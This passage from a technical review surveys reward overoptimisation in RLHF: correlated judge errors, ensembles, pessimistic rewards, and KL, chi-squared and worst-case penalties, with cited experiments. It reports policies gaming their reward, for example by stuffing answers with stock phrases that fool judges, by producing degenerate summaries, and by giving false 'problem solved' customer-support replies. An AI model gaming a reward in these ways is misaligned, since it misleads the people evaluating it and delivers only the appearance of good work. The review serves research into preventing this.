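*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger set of models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for ensembles, because a developer would naturally pick the most accurate models as members.

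Correlated errors are especially harmful when a system treats unanimous approval as proof. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google as judges of factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number or name. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 for both kinds of mistake. For one kind, all three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent judges would have, and for the other, 18 times as often. When the models received a trusted reference text, the unanimous false approvals disappeared. For factual claims, giving the judges better evidence may therefore help more than adding another judge.

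These studies measured right and wrong verdicts on fixed items, but a policy in training can search for whatever the judges have in common. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this directly in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics, with a reward based on the probability a judge gave to answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

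Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four judges from different developers: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again learned to produce stock reasoning that most of the judges scored highly. This is strong evidence that using judges from different developers is not enough by itself, although the judges were small and one was the policy.

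When the model judged itself, showing the judge the true answer on just 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. This was easy to do because school mathematics problems come with an answer key, but for a summary or advice, someone would first have to decide what the true answer is.

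## What is gained and lost by optimising a cautious estimate of the reward?

The average of several reward models' scores does not show how far apart the scores are. A conservative objective lowers the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain, for example because the scores differ widely. The policy then receives a lower reward for text that only some of the reward models rate highly.

### Three ways to combine the scores

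Suppose three reward models score two outputs. Output A gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and output B gets 0.65 from all three. A developer can reward the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity after λ is the variance, which is 0.08 for A and 0 for B.

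| Rule | Output A | Output B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.65 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | B |

The variance rule switches to B when λ is above 0.625, because 0.08λ then exceeds A's lead of 0.05. If every score were ten times as large, the lead would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so the switch would come at 0.0625. A value of λ that suits one set of reward models can therefore be far too high or too low for another.

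Suppose A deserves a score of either 0.9 or 0.3. Choosing B is better only if the chance that A deserves 0.3 exceeds 42%. With three equally trustworthy members, that chance is one in three, so choosing by the mean is better for an output picked at random. But training makes high-scoring outputs more common, and undeserved high scores are overrepresented among them. A cautious estimate is meant to correct for this overrepresentation.

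The minimum across an ensemble of reward models can overstate an output's quality only if every model does. The minimum can also be used in training without separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a reward from each of several policies trained directly on preferences, based on how much more likely that policy makes a response than the reference model does. It then uses the lowest of these rewards.

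### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one imaginary game. The reward of an output is uncertain and follows a distribution $p$. An adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

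$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

To solve this, let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $p$ in terms of $Q^*$ turns the expression in braces into

$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

The divergence is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

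$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For output A, treat the three scores as equally likely. The adversary then shifts probability towards the score of 0.3, and shifts more of it when β is small:

| β | Adversary's weight on 0.3 | Effective reward of A | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
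| 0.05 | almost 100% | 0.35 | −0.10 |

Output B stays at 0.65 throughout, so the preference switches to B at a β of about 0.85. As β grows without limit, changing $p$ becomes too expensive and the effective reward of A approaches the mean, 0.70. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum, 0.30. In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β):

$$\tilde r\approx\bar r-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

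This approximation is exact if the reward is normally distributed. For other distributions it can be badly wrong at small β. In the last row of the table, it gives A a value of −0.10, although no member scored A below 0.3. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the higher terms of the expansion. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

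The derivation assumes that the spread of scores reflects how wrong they might be. It also assumes an adversary, and for simplicity Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty. A second derivation in the same paper leaves out the adversary and reverses both signs, giving $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Uncertainty then raises the reward, and A is worth 0.86 at β = 0.1. The mathematics therefore shows how the cautious rules are related, but not that a developer should be cautious.

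### The first tests

In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared the three rules using ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A gold model supplied the labels, which were either left clean or had 25% flipped. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and answered general instructions.

They first picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, using reward models with 44 million parameters. All three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, while the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with PPO, caution made more difference. These are the shares of prompts on which each ensemble beat a single reward model, according to the gold model, with noisy labels:

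| Optimisation method and reward-model size | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using an ensemble instead of a single reward model. For PPO with the smallest reward models, averaging the ensemble's scores was hardly better than using a single model, and nearly all of the benefit came from using a more cautious estimate than the average.

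Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. The ensembles' results stayed stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty.

With noisy labels, disagreement between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had moved into text on which the reward models disagreed. The penalty largely prevented this, which suggests why caution helped.

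An ensemble of four was noticeably better than one of three, but a fifth member added little. Larger ensembles therefore look more useful than Ahmed and colleagues' decision to stop at three would suggest.

In one set of sample answers, a policy trained on a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle and kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub". The cautious policies avoided this loop, but their rewards did not prevent them from inventing details. One placed the same airport 43 miles from the city and the other placed it about 70 miles east, so at least one of these distances is wrong.

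### Too much pessimism?

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) argues that penalising each output separately is too pessimistic. For example, suppose a policy writes two outputs equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.3 and 0.9. Taking the minimum for each output gives an average of 0.3, although both reward models give the policy an average of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole.

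AdvPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, needs only one reward model. It estimates uncertainty from how far a response lies from the reward model's training data, measured in the model's last layer. It also compares the policy's responses with a set of acceptable reference answers. GPT-4 and human raters compared responses from the AdvPO policy with those from a policy trained on three smaller reward models with a disagreement penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPO won 77% of comparisons on summaries and lost 20%. On conversations it won 43.0% and lost 30.5%, with the rest tied.

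These results don't isolate the effect of pessimism. On summaries, AdvPO also beat a version of itself without the reference answers by 74% to 17%, so those answers contributed a lot. But the ensemble also had a weakness, because its disagreement on summaries did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Increasing the ensemble from three members to five did not help.

Another way to limit pessimism is to apply the minimum to only part of the reward. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave one network five scoring heads, each with its own uncertainty estimate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a weighted sum of the most confident head's score and the lowest score. After 800 steps, giving the lowest score a weight of 60% raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks by 2.42% compared with using the most confident head's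 score alone. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about gaming in open-ended text.

Yan and colleagues also compared training on the lowest score with training on the highest. Training on the lowest score gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It sometimes slowed early progress, but training on the highest score gradually made the model worse. They suggest that missing one good answer does little harm when a prompt has many good answers, while rewarding a bad one can send training in the wrong direction.

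Part of the benefit of a cautious estimate may come from a weaker training signal. When Yan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, using the lowest of five did less damage than using a single one, and a constant reward did the least. The lowest of five random numbers varies only about two thirds as much as a single one. Because random numbers contain no information about quality, the advantage of using the lowest can't come from judging quality better.

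### Is the sign of the update reliable?

Training reinforces only the responses that score above their group's average, so a small error in the reward can matter a lot if it moves a response across that average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily this could happen, using a single reward model.

A reward model usually turns a response into a list of numbers $h_j$, its features, and then adds them up with weights $w$. Let $\bar h$ be the average features of the group. The response's lead over the group, called its advantage, is $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. If an adversary changes the weights by a vector of length ε, the advantage changes by at most $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$. The smallest change in the weights that could reverse its sign is therefore

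$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two responses score 0.3 above their group's average, but the first has features at a distance of 1 from the average and the second at a distance of 4. With ε = 0.1, their advantages become 0.2 and −0.1. Training still reinforces the first response but now makes the second less likely, because a small change in the reward model could put it below average.

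AdvPO instead applies one worst-case reward function to all responses. Ono and colleagues show that, with a reward of this form, a single worst case pushes all responses in the same direction, regardless of which scores are reliable. Their method assumes a different worst case for each response, which they acknowledge is more pessimistic.

In a test of SignCert-PO on summaries of Reddit posts, a stronger reward model compared each summary with a human-written one. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model won 15.7% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training, 47.0% with AdvPO and 60.0% with SignCert-PO. The methods ranked in the same order when a judge from an unrelated model family, Gemma, compared the summaries.

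In Ono and colleagues' experiments, training against an ensemble with a disagreement penalty reached only 6.1%, worse than no reinforcement learning, and one of the resulting summaries consisted largely of the word "help". This seriously challenges Coste and colleagues' findings, but it is not an exact replication, because Ono and colleagues used three members instead of five and penalised the standard deviation instead of the variance. The members were also smaller than the single reward model, but making them the same size did not improve the result. The ensemble did much better with Qwen2.5 models, reaching 59.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, though ordinary training reached 66.9%.

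Much of SignCert-PO's advantage over ordinary training came from avoiding a late collapse. The ordinary Pythia policy won 55.8% of comparisons at its best point, so stopping training there would have recovered most of the difference. A simpler version that ignored the features and reduced the weight of responses close to the average reached 54.3%. With a very small KL penalty of 0.001, SignCert-PO's gold reward also collapsed.

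SignCert-PO also adds little computation. Each training step took 7.47 seconds for the Pythia model, compared with 7.54 for ordinary training and 10.93 for AdvPO. The ensemble took 7.48 seconds using smaller reward models, so its main overhead in this test was the memory needed to hold several of them.

### Good text that looks unusual

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unusual responses. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. A large error means the response is unlike those the network was trained on.

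They tested this by picking the best of up to 512 answers to school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the cautious estimate, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the small network, accuracy ended at 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the cautious estimate. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%.

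Choosing typical answers works well when the model's usual answer tends to be right. It would probably work much less well for a story or an original argument, where a good response may be unusual. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for blocking better answers that are only slightly unusual, but their own penalty can do the same. A large prediction error shows that a response is unfamiliar, but the reward model may still have scored it correctly.

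Disagreement between ensemble members is ambiguous in the same way. If output A is an excellent poem that one reward model scored too low, optimising the minimum score steers training towards the bland alternative.

### When every member is wrong

Caution based on disagreement fails when the members share an error. Suppose each of the five customer-support classifiers described earlier scores the false "problem solved" reply at either 0.95 or 0.30, and all five score ordinary replies at 0.60.

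| Classifiers fooled | Mean for the false reply | Minimum | λ needed to put it below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 3.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No value is enough |

When a fourth classifier makes the same mistake, the classifiers disagree less, so the variance penalty shrinks even though the problem is worse. Taking the minimum works as long as one classifier still gives the false reply a low score. When all five make the mistake, both rules give the reply the full 0.95. The shared preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found is an error of this kind.

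### How cautious should training be?

The right amount of caution can differ sharply between models, even on the same task. SignCert-PO sets ε so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch counts as unreliable. Ono and colleagues varied this share on the Reddit summaries:

| Share counted as unreliable | Wins, Pythia 1B | Wins, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 21.0% | 66.9% |
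| 10% | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 53.4% | 53.6% |

The setting that nearly tripled Pythia's win rate lowered Qwen's by almost seven points. Qwen's KL penalty was ten times as large, which may have left less for the cautious estimate to correct. More cautious settings kept Qwen's policy where the reward model was more accurate, with average accuracy on its summaries rising from 67.1% to 71.7% over the same range. However, the most cautious setting produced the worst summaries.

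Caution still hurt performance when the reward model was trained on more preference data. Ono and colleagues trained Pythia's reward model for 20 rounds on newly generated comparisons, and it overfitted. Ordinary training then won 64.1% of comparisons, while SignCert-PO, the cautious method, won between 43.0% and 56.1%. These were single runs, but SignCert-PO did worse than ordinary training at all six settings.

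Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that most reasonable values of λ worked well. But they judged those values by the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have in ordinary training. Ono and colleagues also used the gold reward to choose the settings for every method they compared.

Hahami and colleagues' formula sets λ to 1/(2β), so developers would not have to choose it. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they found best for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues trained no models, so they offer no evidence that such a large λ would work. Developers can instead ask people to compare outputs from policies trained with different amounts of caution, but each setting requires another training run.

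## Does staying close to a reference model prevent gaming?

A cautious reward requires an estimate of where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Developers can avoid needing that estimate by keeping the policy close to the reference model, on the theory that a reward model is most accurate on text similar to its training data. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model, but it also limits real improvements.

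### What the penalty allows

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy π* has the form given earlier: it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the results add up to 1. To see why no other policy π does better, write the reward as $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. The expected reward of π minus its penalty then becomes

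$$\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

In the customer-support example, one reply in 1,000 falsely says that the problem is solved and scores 0.95, while all other replies score 0.60. The optimum multiplies the odds of a false reply by $e^{0.35/\beta}$:

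| β | False replies | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.025 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.00 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the share of replies with the fault from a small share to about half. The share passes 50% when β falls below the score gap divided by the logarithm of the initial odds against a false reply, which is 0.35/6.9, or about 0.05. A developer would need to know about the fault already to have the two numbers in this calculation.

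The formula treats deserved and undeserved high scores the same way. Suppose one reply in 1,000 instead spots that the customer's refund went to an expired card, and deserves its score of 0.95. It also gets 0.6% of the output at β = 0.2 and 3% at β = 0.1. If the reference model writes both kinds of reply equally rarely, their shares grow equally as β falls. No value of β then improves average quality, because each false reply loses 0.60 and each good one gains only 0.35.

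The penalty does help when good replies start out more common than bad ones. Suppose 5% of the reference model's replies are good and both deserve and receive 0.90, while 0.1% are false but receive 0.95. At β = 0.05, the optimum consists of 91% good replies and 5% false ones, and the average true reward rises from 0.61 to 0.84. At β = 0.01, the false replies' slightly higher score outweighs their rarity, so they make up 75% of the output and the average true reward falls to 0.23. A developer who uses a KL penalty is therefore relying on the reference model to already write good text more often than text the scorer overrates.

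### Is a stronger penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training earlier did. At any given KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward was about the same whatever the penalty's coefficient. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the extra proxy reward came from features that the gold model didn't reward.

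Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting model. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it has the same weakness, because someone has to know where to stop. Developers can't use the proxy reward to decide this, since it is generally highest with little or no penalty. Pang and colleagues point out that developers need a separate evaluator to choose the coefficient. Their Chinese-to-English translator filled its output with ellipses despite a coefficient of 0.1, which they note was 100 times the value in one prominent 2022 project. That comparison is rough because the formula depends on $r/\beta$, so multiplying every score by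 ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

### Rewards with no upper limit

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a small KL divergence guarantees that little can go wrong. The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\bar F(t)$ grows without limit for every $a>0$.

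With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof gives a total probability of $c/t$ to responses that score above $t$ and leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The high-scoring responses then contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, and for large $t$ the cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

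For a heavy tail, $-\log\bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this cost shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. Take $\bar F(t)=1/t^2$ and $c=10$:

| Scores above | Chance in the reference model | Chance in the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

In every row, the rare responses contribute at least 10 to the average. With this tail, they contribute about 20, because responses that score above $t$ average $2t$. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, giving 1% probability to scores above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats from the reference model instead of 0.08.

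In the last row, 99.999% of responses are like those of the reference model. The policy's score is much higher, but its true reward has hardly changed, unless the true reward is heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is a rather strong name because the text doesn't have to get worse.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed β is more likely to move the policy far from the reference model, where quality might still improve. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, because the policy might then gain more reward by making its rare exploits score even higher than by improving its ordinary responses.

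### When the errors are well behaved

Let the proxy reward be $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

In the formula for the optimum, the weight $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy weights true quality exactly as much as if there were no error. The error only wastes part of the KL divergence. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 4 nats gains 2.0 in true reward, compared with 2.8 for an error-free score.

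Random error of this kind does much less harm than error that depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses within one unit of the average get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a response of exactly average quality scores above 6 about once in 740 times, while only about one response in a billion has a true reward that high. Selecting for very high scores therefore finds mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives their average true reward in the limit as 0, but it approaches 1, because a response at the upper end of the mediocre range needs a smaller error to reach a given score. With either limit, the average true reward levels off as the score keeps rising.

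Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

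Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would almost never write it. Using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against the extreme case for these two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and newer scorers may behave differently.

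If reward models are light-tailed, as these measurements suggest, the positive theorem seems to rule out the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. For example, responses with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

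Many current scores, such as rubric marks, lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the extreme case. Responses with a total probability of 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the average. More generally, a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference model can change the average of any such score by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality). If the true reward also lies between 0 and 1, a policy at 0.08 nats can lower its average by at most 0.20. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the reward's full range, so it guarantees nothing. The support classifier's scores are also bounded, but half of the replies were false at 2.9 nats.

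The limit has to apply to each response's score. If developers capped only the average score, a policy could reach the cap with a few extreme-scoring responses and almost no KL divergence from the reference model.

### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true reward using a different measure of distance, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times more likely each response has become, minus 1:

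$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely counts for 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average.

Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the reference model's responses. Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference model. Then

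$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof writes the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. On the reference model's responses, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

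With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 0.25, a policy that gains 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy must gain at least 0.125 in true reward. If it gains only 0.2 on the proxy, the formula allows a loss of 0.125. With a correlation of 0.4, even a policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy could lose 0.15 in true reward. A weaker correlation therefore requires a stronger penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues set the penalty's strength in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

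In the support example, the χ² divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence as a rare false reply becomes common. When the false reply reaches 3% of the output, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the χ² divergence is about 1. At 52%, they are 2.9 and 273. If ordinary replies vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the classifier scores all of them exactly right, its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the true reward, despite the fault. If false replies then take over 52% of the output and nothing else changes, the bound allows a loss of 3.2 standard deviations. The actual loss is 3.1, so the bound can be very close to the actual loss.

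Under a χ² penalty, a response's probability grows only in proportion to its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially. The χ² penalty therefore limits rare exploits much more, but it also limits rare excellent answers. The bound is also sometimes useless. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed examples where a policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't above zero for any policy. The bound also doesn't cover responses that the reference model would never write.

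They tested both penalties in the language-model experiment described earlier. These are the medians and standard deviations over five runs:

| Policy | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a fall of about 7 points but improved the text by only about half a point. χ²'s lead over KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, although χ² also worked well over a wider range of coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each penalty using the gold reward, which a developer would not have.

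### One reply or a long task

A chatbot that answers one prompt can change only its answer, so comparing two policies' distributions over answers covers everything they might do. Measuring KL divergence over whole responses gives the same result as adding it up token by token, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text.

An agent's actions change the situations it faces later. Suppose an agent taking 200 steps has a 0.1% chance at each step of deleting a file it should have kept. Raising that chance to 1% adds only 0.014 nats of KL divergence per step, but it increases the chance that the file is gone by the end from 18% to 87%.

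Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of this kind, based only on the average change in action probabilities, can guarantee an improvement in true reward on long tasks. They proposed comparing how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation and take each action there. Since nobody can compute this directly, they trained a second network to tell which policy a situation came from and used its output to estimate the difference.

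In a simulation of insulin dosing, a reward for saving money led policies to give too little insulin. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Penalising changes in action probabilities did not improve on this, giving −73.4 thousand with KL and −74.8 thousand with χ². Penalising changes in both the situations the policy reached and the actions it took raised the true reward to −48.9 thousand with KL and −47.6 thousand with χ². This was a medical simulation, but the same reasoning applies to a language model that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

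### Training for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound suggests a more direct approach, which is to find the worst true reward that fits the known correlation and train against that. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* solves this problem exactly. In the same units as before, the worst possible change in true reward is

$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

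The important change is the $g^2$ under the root, which accounts for the part of the policy's movement away from the reference model that produced the gain on the proxy. Only the rest can go towards something harmful that the proxy doesn't measure. With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² divergence of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the guaranteed improvement is 0.14, compared with 0.125 from the simpler bound.

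In a language-model experiment, the reference model had a gold reward of 15.97. Worst-case training raised it to 16.32, a reward ensemble to 16.12 and the earlier χ² method to 16.51. Under the worst reward consistent with a correlation of 0.4, the χ² policy scored −1.84 and the worst-case policy −0.10, where the reference model scores 0 by definition. Worst-case training therefore improved the gold reward by about a third less than the χ² method, but did much better under a worst-case reward that might not exist. Its score under that reward was still slightly below the reference model's, so at this correlation the method did not guarantee any improvement.

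Developers also have to choose a value for the correlation. The paper suggests obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference model's outputs, calculating a confidence interval for the correlation, and using the lower end. For text, developers should compare responses to the same prompt because, as the earlier example of easy and hard prompts showed, a scorer can have a high overall correlation with quality and still give the worse answer to every prompt a higher score.

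### Moving the reference model

Some developers have stopped using a KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training. The paper tests two alternatives that let the policy move further from the reference model.

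The first is a reference reset, which replaces the reference model with the current policy after a set number of steps. By the formula for the optimum, each stage multiplies a response's probability by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ complete stages at β produce the same policy as one stage at β/$i$. In the support example, four stages at β = 0.2 would give 52% false replies, the same as a single stage at 0.05. If training always reached the optimum, resets would only be a slower way to weaken the penalty.

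In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than a fixed penalty for three of the four policies they trained. For the smallest Pythia policy, they tried a range of fixed coefficients and none matched the resets. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the preference labels and the gold score. These are the shares of comparisons with a reference summary that each policy won:

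| Policy | Before training | Fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They attribute the benefit to what happens late in each stage. After every reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters affected the reward less. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's text, which helped the next stage.

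### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

The second alternative aims for flat regions directly. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. The method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

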